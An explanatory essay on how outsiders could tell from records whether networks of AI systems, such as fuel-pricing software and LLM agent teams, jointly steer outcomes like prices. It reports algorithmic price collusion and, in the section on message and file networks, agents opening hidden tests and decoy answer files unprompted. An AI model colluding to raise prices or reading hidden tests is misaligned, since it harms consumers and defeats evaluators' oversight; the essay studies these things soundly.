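# Inferring from observational data whether networks of deployed AI systems jointly pursue a goal

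## What would have to be shown, and why records alone make it hard

Firms and individuals now run AI systems that set prices, trade, post on social networks and message each other. Because these systems react to each other, researchers and regulators have begun to ask whether a network of them can jointly steer an outcome, and how an outsider could tell. Suppose, for example, that two petrol stations face each other across a road, with different owners and no other station nearby. In the same spring, both owners install software that sets the pump price. A year later, each station's margin, the difference between what it pays for fuel and what it charges, has risen from eight pence a litre to ten. An outsider can look up every price the two stations charged and the wholesale cost on each day. What would show that the two programs steer the price together?

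### Collective goal pursuit

Several systems pursue a goal collectively, or engage in "joint steering", when together they hold an outcome at a target or move it towards one, and when they would act differently if circumstances changed so that other actions served that target. The second condition matters more, and it comes from work on single agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper compares a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Both are very effective at producing an outcome. But if customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably change its price, whereas the rock would not change if the pipe were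 wider.

For a group, the test applies to the members' combined actions, roughly as in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026). In the petrol case, the target might be the two stations' total profit. If a bypass drew off the through traffic, so that total profit now peaked at a lower price, two programs jointly steering toward that target would lower both prices to that level, whereas two programs stuck at their usual price would not.

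Prices can move together without joint steering. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Enhanced monitoring report in response to the Middle East conflict* (2026) that fuel prices at the four largest supermarkets generally moved closely together between December 2025 and the beginning of May 2026. Sellers who face the same wholesale market would show that pattern even if they ignored one another. Joint steering also doesn't require the members to do the same thing. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which groups of ten language-model agents each proposed an integer, and the integers had to add up to a hidden number. If all ten agents raise their guesses by the same amount, they overshoot together. Groups did better only when they combined integration across the group with differentiation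 between its members.

Riedl's agents also show that communicating is separate from having a common target. They worked on a common target without sending each other messages. No agent saw the others' guesses or knew how many others there were, and the only feedback was a collective "too high" or "too low". Two programs can also exchange price quotes without having a common target.

A bad joint outcome is even weaker evidence of a shared goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes two simple pricing bots on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Their interaction produced that price, but it benefited nobody, including their owners. Riedl's groups, by contrast, had a common target and harmed no one.

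### What a record leaves out

A claim about a goal is a claim about what the systems would have done in circumstances that did not arise. Observational data, meaning records of systems the investigator did not control, contain only what the systems actually did.

If both stations charge 150 pence every day for a month, at least three rules could have produced that same record. Each program may copy the price that the other station charged the day before. Each owner may have entered 150 as a fixed price. Or the two programs may keep the price at 150 because it gives the pair its highest total profit.

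If the manager of one station cuts its price by hand to 145 for a single day, the copying rule makes the two stations swap prices every morning from then on, with one at 145 and the other at 150. With fixed prices, both return to 150 the next day. A jointly steering pair might also return to 150, if a one-day cut loses them too little money to be worth a response. This disturbance therefore exposes the copying rule but may not distinguish fixed prices from joint steering. The bypass would distinguish them, because fixed prices would stay at 150 while the steering pair would move to the new best price. An investigator needs a change to which the candidate explanations predict different responses, and a long, quiet record may contain no changes at all.

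In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any amount of evidence could settle such questions objectively. They imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end, where each mouse smells the cheese and sees the other's move. An analyst can model the mice as partners, who both gain if either reaches the cheese, or as competitors, and has to choose a model before measuring anything. They also ask how anyone could distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. The two stations might aim for a high total profit, or for a high total profit split equally. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

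That seems right, but an investigator can name a target in advance and test whether it predicts the stations' response to a change better than the alternatives do, without settling what the programs "really" want. If two targets predict the same response to every change that ever occurs, the records can't show which is correct. Such work can support an as-if joint objective, meaning that the behaviour fits the maximisation of a shared goal, whether or not anything in the system represents that goal.

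### Five explanations for two wider margins

Human operators, the people or firms that prompt, configure or override a deployed system, may have widened the margins themselves. One British fuel retailer told the CMA that around November and December 2025 it had changed its pricing strategy to focus on higher margins, to recover its investment in its sites. In a table of prices, that decision looks the same as one made by software. Operators also work against their own software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. Many adopted it, but there was only limited evidence that it helped sellers to collude, and participants repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices.

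Even when nobody intervenes in a system, the goal may belong to the people who built or run it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat does not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Pricing software with a fixed rule may be similar, in that it keeps applying the rule and the goal comes from the owner, who would replace the rule if it failed.

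Systems with shared training or software, meaning that they come from the same model, data or vendor's product, can behave alike without any contact between them. For example, if two stations run copies of a program that tests higher prices on weekday mornings, both will test higher prices then. A common vendor can also coordinate prices among its customers. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, consider collusion among the "spokes" of a hub, which are the adopters of the same software. A vendor that deliberately sets prices for both stations is a human operator in the sense above, but if the copies merely resemble each other, nobody is coordinating them.

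Common shocks are changes in cost or demand that reach both stations at once. From early March to mid-May 2026, after conflict broke out in the Middle East, the average British petrol price was 18.4 pence a litre above its February level. The CMA calculated that crude oil and the refining spread (the difference in price between crude and refined fuel) had added 19.9 pence, more than the whole rise. For diesel, they accounted for 31.1 pence of the 35.3 pence rise. Such shocks affect margins less than prices, but they can still change margins because retailers pay for fuel with different delays. When wholesale prices climb, a retailer whose costs lag further behind the market earns more for a while. The CMA found one such retailer in March.

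Each system may also be pursuing its own goal. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) defines algorithmic pricing as software agents setting prices automatically to maximise the seller's profits, and the definition does not mention anyone else's profits. In Bertrand competition, the textbook model in which sellers of identical goods choose prices simultaneously, sellers with equal costs undercut each other until no margin remains. Real fuel stations differ in location, and drivers do not compare every price, so a station acting alone can often keep a margin. It can also gain by raising its price when a neighbour does. The CMA calls it "passive pricing" when retailers align their prices with local competitors' instead of basing them on their own costs.

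An episode from late March 2026 shows how hard such conduct is to interpret. One retailer cut petrol and diesel by several pence a litre, and its rivals did not respond. It sold far more fuel, several of its pumps ran dry, and on 28 and 29 March it raised its prices again. The CMA's evidence suggested that each rival had its own reasons not to cut prices, because wholesale costs were rising and volatile and there were worries about running out of stock. Without that evidence, the same behaviour could look like rivals defending a high price together.

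Joint steering, the remaining possibility, requires the stations' pricing to follow their combined profit even when a different price would earn an individual station more at the moment. For example, a program might pass up a profitable undercut, or answer the other's cut in a way that loses money now but brings both prices back up. The line between this and own-goal pricing is hard to draw, because two sellers who each care only about their own long-run profit can sustain a high price if each expects the other to punish a cut. Under the definition above, such a pair steers jointly if it would also move to a new price when that served the pair better, regardless of the objective the programmer wrote into each program.

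The explanations predict different things about other stations and about what happens if one of the two programs fails and the station's staff set prices by hand.

| Explanation | Where else the wider margin should appear | What station A does when station B's program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | Wherever owners made the same decision, with or without software | Keeps its margin until its owner intervenes |
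| Shared training or software | At stations that run the same software, including those with no contact | Carries on, since its own copy still runs |
| Common shocks | At all stations that face the same costs and demand | Follows costs and demand, whatever B does |
| Each system's own goal | Wherever a wider margin pays a station acting alone | Moves to the price that pays A best against B's new price |
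| Joint steering | Only where the neighbouring systems react to each other | Gives up profit to bring B's price back, or loses the wider margin |

More than one of these can be true of the same two stations, and good records do not always separate them. The CMA can compel retailers to hand over revenue, cost and sales data. It used figures from 11 retailers that together sell about 60% of Britain's fuel, and read internal documents from some of them. Average margins rose from 10.7 pence a litre in 2025 to 11.3 in April 2026, and the regulator still had two possible explanations. Retailers might have been reacting to volatile wholesale prices, or keeping prices up as costs fell, perhaps through passive pricing. A later CMA (2026) update, with data to the end of June, found no evidence that retailers had actively changed their strategies to exploit the crisis, but left concerns about weak competition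 for further analysis in the autumn. These inquiries covered fuel retailers in general, and pricing software would have made the causes harder to separate.

### Why investigators seldom get to experiment

In a laboratory, the investigator can make a change and observe its effect. Riedl randomly assigned instructions to the number-guessing groups. Groups with plain instructions showed little coordinated alignment between agents, while an added instruction to think about the other agents appears to have made the groups' collective behaviour stable. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the agents' operators or training cannot easily explain the result. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) calls for more work of this kind and treats tracing interventions to their collective effects as essential.

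Outside the laboratory, the two petrol stations belong to different firms. Either firm can switch off its own program, but a test of the pair needs both, and neither has much reason to volunteer for a study that might end in an accusation of collusion. The systems are also confidential. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) observe in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available, even about who has adopted new software. When Britain's CMA stepped up its monitoring of fuel prices, it explained that the figures needed for a thorough analysis of profitability are not public and that it has to obtain them by formal notice.

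An experiment that made two programs more likely to collude would also make real drivers pay the higher price, and few of them would have agreed to take part. No single authority could order the test either. The CMA can demand data, but it does not set or approve retailers' fuel prices. This gap in authority is wider when the systems belong to many owners in several countries. Simulation avoids some of these obstacles, and Kenton and colleagues expect their methods for discovering agents to work best where experiments are easy to run, as in software. But simulating the two stations would require both firms' code and a believable model of the town's drivers.

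### Borrowing changes that somebody else made

Investigators therefore look for a natural experiment, which is a change they did not make, such as an outage or a ban, that affects some systems and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a data centre fault might stop one vendor's pricing software in some towns but not others. A change that affects everybody is much less useful. Britain's Fuel Finder scheme, which makes pump prices available to comparison apps, covers retailers who sell 99% of the country's road fuel, according to the CMA, so there are almost no unaffected stations to compare.

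Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If margins fell from ten pence to seven in the towns with the outage, and from ten to nine elsewhere, the estimated effect of the outage is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2 pence. The method removes the effect of any shock that hits both groups equally. It assumes that without the outage both groups would have changed by the same amount.

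Often there is no outage, and the investigator has to compare stations that chose the software with stations that did not. An ambitious new manager may buy the software and raise prices for the same reason. The manager is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things move together even if neither affects the other. One remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations, used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument for adoption by its stations. This instrument would be invalid if headquarters sent out the software with an order to charge more.

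Identification means that the data, together with stated assumptions, rule out all explanations but one. Suppose that station B's program fails for a week, station A's margin drops by two pence, and margins in comparable towns do not move. Common shocks are then an unlikely cause, and so is shared software, because A's copy kept running. But B's staff may have cut its price by hand, and A may have lowered its own price to compete, so the drop does not identify joint steering.

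## What theory says can be learned from passive records

Investigators often have no outage or rule change to use as a natural experiment, only a record of the systems running as usual. Formal work on agency and control systems shows how much such a passive record can establish about a joint goal, though some limits on what it can establish remain however long the record is.

### When a group counts as one agent

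Jørgensen and colleagues define a collective agent in several steps, starting from a causal model with two layers. One layer contains events, such as Monday's price at station A and the litres it sold that day. The other contains mechanisms, the rules that generate the events: A's pricing rule, B's pricing rule and the way drivers respond to prices. Mechanisms can depend on each other. For example, A's software may have adopted its rule in response to B's.

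The paper then defines a standard of rationality, which specifies the rules a rational pursuer of a given goal could adopt for each possible setting of the other mechanisms. It mostly uses "best response", under which a rule qualifies if no alternative would achieve more of the goal on average while the other mechanisms stay the same. A mechanism is an agent with that goal if its rule qualifies in every possible setting, including those that never arise. By this test alone, almost any mechanism would count as an agent, because every rule is a best response for a goal whose value never changes. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings.

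To move from individuals to a group, the investigator writes a simpler model in which one decision-maker, the pair, chooses both prices. Two translations connect the models. One of them, τ, converts detailed events into events in the simple model. The other, ω, converts changes in the detailed mechanisms into changes in the simple ones. The simple model is valid if this holds for every change i that ω covers:

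P(τ(detailed events) after i) = P(simple events after ω(i))

In the petrol example, the bypass lowers demand. An investigator could work out the two programs' new prices in the detailed model, or could enter the lower demand in the simple model and let the pair choose the prices with the highest total profit. The comparison succeeds if both methods give the same distribution of prices. The two stations form a collective agent if every such comparison succeeds and the pair is an agent in the simple model.

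A passive record bears only on the comparison in which i is no change. In that case, the equation requires only that the simple model reproduce the usual prices, which many wrong models can do. The rest of the definition concerns what happens after interventions. A natural experiment can stand in for some of those interventions, but never all of them.

Knowing the members' own goals is also not enough to tell whether a group is a collective agent. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each agent makes the best choice given the other's current choice (best response), the two can stay at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would never pick that outcome, so the pair is not a collective agent under best response, even though its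 members want the same thing. The pair is a collective agent if each member chooses on the assumption that the other will respond to its choice. A record in which both always chose 1 would be consistent with either way of choosing.

A system can have a goal that none of its parts has. In actor-critic learning, a common method of training AI systems, a "critic" learns to predict rewards and an "actor" learns to take actions the critic rates highly. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the two together form an agent whose goal is the reward.

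Their paper also shows that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if every member follows a rule that would stay the same whatever happened to the other mechanisms, provided the translation meets a technical condition. Two owners who had each permanently set their price at 150 pence would be following such rules, but nobody could confirm this from a log of constant prices.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

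A simulation in the same paper shows how ambiguous goals are, even for an investigator who already assumes that a group is an agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them vote on how much to pollute. If each country acts as a single agent of the kind the paper assumes, its pollution q is

q = α/2 − δQ

where Q is the world total, α/2 is what the country would emit if the total did it no harm, and δ is how far it cuts back for each unit of the total. Suppose that a country emits 0.3 when the world total is 1. The values α = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 fit, because 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. But α = 1 and δ = 0.2 fit equally well, because 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A country with a large appetite for pollution and a strong aversion to the damage looks the same as a country with less of both, and a century of identical readings would not separate them. If events elsewhere brought the total down to 0.8, the country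 with δ = 0.1 would emit 0.32 and the one with δ = 0.2 would emit 0.34.

Jørgensen and colleagues made changes of that kind by altering the preferences of citizens in the other countries and leaving the country of interest alone. For two of their three voting systems, they estimated δ from how that country's pollution moved with the total. Then they trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions and tested the single-agent model on 500 new ones, against a baseline that always predicted the pre-intervention pollution levels. The model's error was 95% lower than the baseline's when countries used a voting system that gives citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and 88.6% lower when the median vote decided. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's. Groups can therefore resemble a single agent to different degrees,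 and investigators can measure the degree. However, these investigators had built the population themselves and could intervene in it as often as they liked.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise another difficulty for passive observation in criticising a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under that definition, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimises some goal predicts its behaviour well. But in a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so an observer cannot tell aimless wandering from pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude goals that a system has no power to affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal depends on how the analyst describes the situation. The same problem can arise with pricing records. If two stations would earn the same total profit at any price from 148 to 152 pence, their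 choice within that range is no evidence of whether they aim for total profit.

A small experiment suggests that a firm's model weights would not readily reveal a goal to someone who obtained them. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing, but the experiment tested only two kinds of classifier and does not rule out better methods.

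Rajcic and Søgaard describe a reply from people who measure goal-directedness, which is that goals may be elusive in theory while measures of them remain useful in practice. They are open to this, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and keep to settings that suit the method. They also describe a refinement by Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what a system is capable of and then check how fully it uses that capability towards the goal. This distinguishes a system that does not pursue the goal from one that lacks the ability to achieve it. However, it needs controlled tests of capability, which an outsider can seldom run on somebody else's pricing software.

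### Successful control removes the correlation

Even when everyone agrees on the target, good steering can erase the statistical trace that an investigator would look for first. Suppose that several systems try to hold an outcome y at zero, and that

y = d + u + a

In a simple example, the outcome y is the sum of d, a disturbance that the systems observe; u, a disturbance that they do not; and a, the sum of their actions. The two disturbances are independent, with variances of 1 for d and 0.04 for u. The systems cancel what they observe, so a = −d and y = u. The covariance between actions and outcome is then Cov(−d, u) = 0. Plots of y against a and against d show no relationship, and an analyst might conclude that neither has any effect. Yet without the systems the outcome would be d + u, and its variance would rise from 0.04 to 1.04, a factor of 26.

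Adding d to a regression does not help, because a and d always move in exact opposition, so a never changes while d stays fixed. Random mistakes by the systems can help. If a = −d + e, where e is a random error unrelated to either disturbance, a regression that includes d recovers the true effect of a on y, a one-unit increase in y per unit of a. But if the systems consistently under-correct, so that a = −0.9d, the correlation between a and y is about −0.45, even though raising a raises y.

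Economists call this problem "Friedman's thermostat". In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman (2003) reported that the US Federal Reserve had kept inflation (y) low and steady since 1988 by adjusting money growth (a) to offset swings in velocity (d), the rate at which money changes hands. According to his figures, as quoted by the economics site Econlib, the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity rose from 1988 to 1997, then raised it to 7.5% a year while velocity fell. Money growth more than doubled while inflation stayed fairly steady, so a simple plot of the two could suggest that money has no effect on prices.

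The economist Nick Rowe illustrates the argument with a driver who uses the accelerator to hold a steady speed over hills. In the passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he warns that a regression of speed on accelerator and hills reflects the driver's forecast errors instead of the true relationship. The slips in the example above gave the right answer only because they were unrelated to u. If the driver tends to ease off where an unseen headwind begins, the regression confuses the effect of the accelerator with that of the wind.

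Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, extends the example into a general objection to many statistical methods for inferring causes from passive data. These methods assume "faithfulness", which means that causally connected variables are correlated unless the structure of the causal graph itself forces the correlation to zero. Effects that cancel exactly would violate this assumption. Researchers usually treat such cancellation as a freak coincidence, but it is the purpose of a control system.

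Kennaway simulated a controller that measured only the outcome and, unlike the systems above, could not observe the disturbance at all. It kept adjusting its output at a rate proportional to the remaining error. Although the output acted directly on the outcome, the correlation between them was 0.002 over 1,000 simulated seconds. The output's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, even though the disturbance reached the controller only through the outcome. More data or small changes to the controller's settings would not restore the correlation between output and outcome.

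That −0.999 is still useful to an investigator who can measure the disturbance and has independent reason to expect it to move the outcome. Kennaway contrasts the controller with a ball in a bowl. A steady push shifts the ball's resting place in proportion to the force, whereas the controller brings the outcome back to its target. If an outcome returns fully to the same value while the disturbance continues, that suggests active correction.

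However, active correction need not be joint. In the example, the total is the same whether two systems each supply −d/2, one supplies all of −d while the other does nothing, or a human operator makes the correction. Separate logs would show who acted, but not whether one system would take up the other's share after a partial outage. The petrol stations can produce the same pattern without any contact. If each program adds ten pence to its own wholesale cost, both margins stay steady and both prices follow costs closely.

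### Transfer entropy and synergy

Correlation captures only straight-line relationships. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is broader. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Transfer entropy applies the idea to time series. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from station A to station B is

I(B's next price; A's current price | B's current price)

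The bar means "given", so transfer entropy from A to B measures how much A's price improves a forecast of B's next price for someone who already knows B's current one. Suppose A tosses a coin each day to choose a price of 145 or 150 pence, and B copies that price a day later. The transfer entropy is one bit from A to B and zero from B to A. Unlike plain correlation, transfer entropy has a direction, so it can detect prediction that runs only one way.

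Suppose instead that the wholesale price jumps at random between two levels, and that A follows it the same day and B a day later. The record is identical and the transfer entropy is again one bit, although neither station responds to the other. Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. In the control example, if u is unpredictable from one moment to the next, the transfer entropy from the actions to the outcome is zero. Slow sampling causes a similar failure. Kennaway describes an electrical circuit in which voltage completely determines current, but readings taken too far apart contain almost no information about the connection. Daily price records could fail in this way if the programs react within minutes.

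Synergy is information about a target that several sources provide only jointly. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end. If both switches are in random positions, an observer needs to know both positions to learn anything about whether the light is on. The transfer entropy from either switch alone would be zero. Ordinary wiring produces this synergy, so synergy does not require a goal.

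Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used synergy to study the number-guessing groups described earlier. For two agents, the method divides the information that their current guesses contain about their joint next guesses into four parts: what only the first agent's guess supplies, what only the second's supplies, what both supply redundantly, and the synergy. A separate test covers the whole group. With V for the group's error (the sum of the guesses minus the hidden number) and X for each agent's guess relative to an equal share of that number, it calculates

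S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

where the sum runs over the agents. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. If several agents supply the same information, the sum counts it several times, so S can be negative even when synergy exists.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules of the game. The second gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. To check that the measures were not picking up noise, Riedl recalculated them on shuffled data. One shuffle broke the link between guesses and particular agents. Another shifted agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke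 its alignment with the rest.

Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on S, no more than expected by chance. The evidence was strong only when Riedl pooled the groups, which an outsider with the record of a single network cannot do. The pooled results also differed from those for another measure, the information that three agents' guesses jointly contain about the group's next error. In the table, a small p-value means that chance would rarely produce a result so far above zero.

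| Instructions | p-value for S, the whole-group test | p-value for information from three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 |
| Personas | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.85 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Synergy appeared even in the plain groups, whose agents were poorly aligned. All the groups had the same assigned goal, and their success rates did not differ significantly. Synergy and redundancy predicted success in combination, but neither did alone. Riedl also tested whether the instruction to think about others improved performance by increasing synergy, and the result was borderline (p = 0.053).

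The main obstacle for an outside investigator is not knowing the target. The group's error was meaningful in Riedl's experiment only because Riedl had set the hidden number. An investigator studying two petrol stations would have to choose a quantity, such as total profit or the average price. A positive result would show that the stations' joint behaviour predicts that quantity, but not that they aim for it. Riedl's agents also all reacted to the same feedback each round, and programs that watch the same public price index could become aligned in a similar way.

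### Networks of messages and files

Some logs record who contacted whom. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, analysed 1,902 runs in which copies of a single Claude model did programming tasks, alone or in teams of up to sixteen. They represented each run as a network in which agents and files are points, and each message, file write or file read is a timestamped link. In the "distributed" task, agents held different parts of one specification. In the "chained" task, each agent was responsible for consecutive steps of a process.

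Two agents counted as partners if at least one had sent the other two or more messages. In eight-agent teams, the average agent had 5.47 of a possible seven partners on the distributed task and 2.99 on the chained task. Clustering, which is how often an agent's partners are also partners of each other, was 0.81 on the distributed task and 0.38 on the chained one. Both kinds of team had the same sort of goal, code that passes a set of tests, so the density of the network reflected how the work was divided. Naming one agent as coordinator did not produce a hub.

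A team can work together successfully even when its messaging network is sparse. On a sixteen-step chain, sixteen agents had an average of only 0.28 one-to-one messaging partners each, but the team succeeded in all twenty runs where it could choose whether to use shared files. The agents had switched to shared files and messages addressed to the whole team, so someone who saw only the one-to-one messages would have seen almost no coordination. Heavy messaging can also accompany failure. When eight agents each owned one step of an eight-step calculation, all ten runs failed over when to round the figures. The teams discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the four-agent teams, which succeeded nine times out of ten.

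The timing of messages is also easy to misread. On the distributed task, the average number of messages per run rose from 6.1 with two agents to 71.3 with eight, but much of the increase came from early first contacts between pairs. Results also varied when Destefanis and Aste ran identical configurations in two sessions. Message counts differed significantly between sessions in 13 of 27 comparisons on the distributed task and in none of the 27 on the chained task. In one distributed-task comparison, the average fell from 31.4 messages per run to 2.0. An investigator who compares two networks using a single run of each could therefore mistake ordinary variation for a difference in coordination.

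File reads were the most misleading measure. Eight-agent teams on the distributed task averaged 38.8 reads per run, which looks like intensive use of shared work, but only about 15 were of the team's own files. In most of the others, agents opened the reference solution, the hidden tests or files from other runs, which no prompt had asked them to do. Destefanis and Aste then ran 244 more runs with decoys in place of the hidden material, and in 80% of them an agent opened the decoy for the test file. They could identify these reads because their logs recorded each file's location, though reads through the command line were not logged. This pattern still leaves open whether the agents had a joint goal, since copies of one model may each look for the answers on their own. A record of which agent opened which file does not show whether the agent was searching for the team or only for itself.

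## What happened when sellers adopted pricing software

When sellers adopt pricing software, they create some of the variation that a record of stable conditions lacks. A town may go from two people setting prices to one person and one program, and later to two programs, and an outsider can see how prices changed at each step. But sellers choose when to adopt the software, so adoption is not a natural experiment.

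### Inferring adoption from price records

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority within a minute. In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues used these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. After subtracting tax and the nearest regional wholesale price, they found an average margin of 8.3 cents a litre.

A trade magazine reported that pricing software had reached German gas stations in the summer of 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. The team therefore looked for structural breaks, or lasting changes in how a station set its prices. For each station, they split the record at every possible week, measured how much better separate before-and-after patterns fitted the data than a single pattern, and kept the week with the largest improvement. They applied this test to three markers: how many times a day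 a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. At stations with a break, the average number of daily changes rose from six to nine, and the average response time fell from 64 minutes to 54.

A single break is weak evidence of adoption, because 13,133 stations had at least one. The team counted a station as an adopter only if its strongest breaks in two markers fell within four weeks of each other. That left 3,323 stations, over half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. According to a summary by Clark and Ershov, the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted kept those two markers, the number of price changes and the response time, and added two more, how strongly a station's prices responded to shocks in crude oil prices and in local weather. By that definition, about 20% of stations were adopters.

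This procedure detects a change in pricing regardless of its cause. The draft's markers were based on the advertised features of software from the Danish firm a2i Systems. The trade magazine had described that software as available in Germany, but a2i told the team that it had never been active there. Harrington (2024) nonetheless writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software. Another vendor, Kalibrate, had contracts with brands in Germany, but nobody outside the firms knows which program ran at which station.

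### How much margins rose

In a simple comparison of adopters with other stations, allowing for each station's usual margin and for national trends, the team found that adoption had a negligible effect on margins. They had reason to distrust that comparison because, before anyone adopted, the future adopters were in denser areas and faced more competitors. The adopters may also have differed in ways the data did not show.

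The higher margins appear only when the analysis instruments for a station's adoption with the share of its brand's other stations that had already adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise and support new software, which makes adoption more likely at each of its stations, but it has little reason to time that help to suit conditions at any one station. In the January 2021 draft, a station was 6.5 percentage points more likely to adopt when the share among its brand's other stations was ten points higher. With this instrument, adoption raised margins by an estimated 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9% of the average margin.

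The estimates changed between versions of the study, along with the definition of an adopter.

| Version | How the team identified adopters | Margin rise for adopters | Margin rise where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 draft | Two of three markers within eight weeks | 9% | 28%, in two-station markets |
| January 2021 draft | Two of three markers within four weeks | 9% | 38%, in two-station markets |
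| Accepted article, summarised by Clark and Ershov | Two of four markers within four weeks | About 15% | Almost 40%, in two- and three-station markets |

In a notice for a 2024 webinar, Ershov gave another figure for two- and three-station markets, 30%. The 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* still uses the first draft's figure, 28%, but attributes it to the published article.

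To find out whether the software had changed competition, the team compared stations that had a competitor in their postcode with stations that had none. If the software raised margins by forecasting demand better or tracking wholesale costs more closely, margins should rise at these local monopolies too. Assad and colleagues report in the published abstract that margins rose only at stations with competitors. In the January 2021 draft, margins rose by 0.9 cents at those stations and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents at monopolies. The standard error on the monopoly figure was 0.5 cents, so the plausible range runs from about −0.7 to 1.3 cents. Because that range includes the 0.9 cents found at stations with competitors, the draft's monopoly comparison is suggestive at best.

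### One adopter or two

The contrast between one adopter and two is more informative. If the software raised each adopter's margin by a fixed amount, whatever its neighbour used, the average margin in a two-station market would rise half as much with one adopter as with two. The January 2021 draft put the rise with two adopters at 3.2 cents, which would imply 1.6 cents with one. Its estimate for one adopter was −0.8 cents, with a plausible range of roughly −2.4 to 0.8. The team found no significant change in margins at stations where only the rival had adopted, so there is no clear sign that a neighbour's loss offset a gain for the adopter.

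So the effect seems to depend on the two programs together. This is expected under joint steering, but not if each program produces a benefit separately. However, only 69 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets had one station adopt the software and the other follow later, and in about 30 more both adopted in the same month. With so few cases, the 3.2-cent estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from just under 1 cent to more than 5.

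The increase was also slow. In the first six months after both stations adopted the software, the estimated rise was 0.6 cents, which was not statistically significant. It was 1.2 cents in the next six months, which was marginally significant, and 3.9 cents after a year. The team compares this with simulations by Calvano and colleagues, in which learning programs took a very long time to settle on high prices. If the programs had simply been bad at competing, margins should have started high and fallen as the programs improved.

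After both stations adopted the software, the probability that one responded to the other's price cut with its own cut within five minutes also rose, by 18 percentage points. They did not become quicker to follow price rises. In markets without adopters, the usually more expensive station was the cheaper one on about 10% of days. The estimated fall when both stations adopted was 13 percentage points, which can't be exact because it exceeds the baseline, but it suggests that undercutting nearly disappeared. The team concludes that each program learned from the other that undercutting is unprofitable.

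Response time was also one of the draft's markers of adoption, so some increase in quick responses was built into the definition. That definition does not account for the difference between responses to price cuts and to price rises. The main result for margins also held when the team identified adopters without using response times.

### Could something else produce the German result?

Random mistakes in identifying adopters would mostly make the estimated effect smaller. Mistakes related to margins would be worse. For example, two station managers who had reached an unspoken understanding might start to change prices more often and respond faster to each other's changes, and the test would mistake this human coordination for software adoption at both stations. The instrument offers some protection because it relies on what happened at the brand's other stations, which an understanding in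 one town would not affect.

The method offers much less protection against a change of strategy across a whole brand, because an order from headquarters could change pricing at many stations at once. The calculation also magnifies any direct effect of such an order. Suppose 40% of one brand's stations show breaks and none of another's do. On the draft's figures, a station of the first brand is then 26 percentage points more likely to adopt the software. If that brand's headquarters had also told every station to charge 0.2 cents more, the method would divide 0.2 by 0.26 and attribute a gain of nearly 0.8 cents to the software, even if the software had no effect.

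A simple order from headquarters to charge more would raise margins whether or not the station across the road belonged to a brand with a similar order. The contrast between one adopter and two is therefore evidence against such an order, but not against an order to match every price cut and never start one, because that policy is most profitable when the neighbour does the same. Shell introduced a policy of this general kind in Germany in 2015, when it promised loyalty-card holders that each station would match the lowest price among the ten nearest. Assad and colleagues cite earlier research which found that average prices rose very quickly afterwards. Their own results were similar when they excluded markets with Shell stations, but other headquarters could have adopted less publicised policies.

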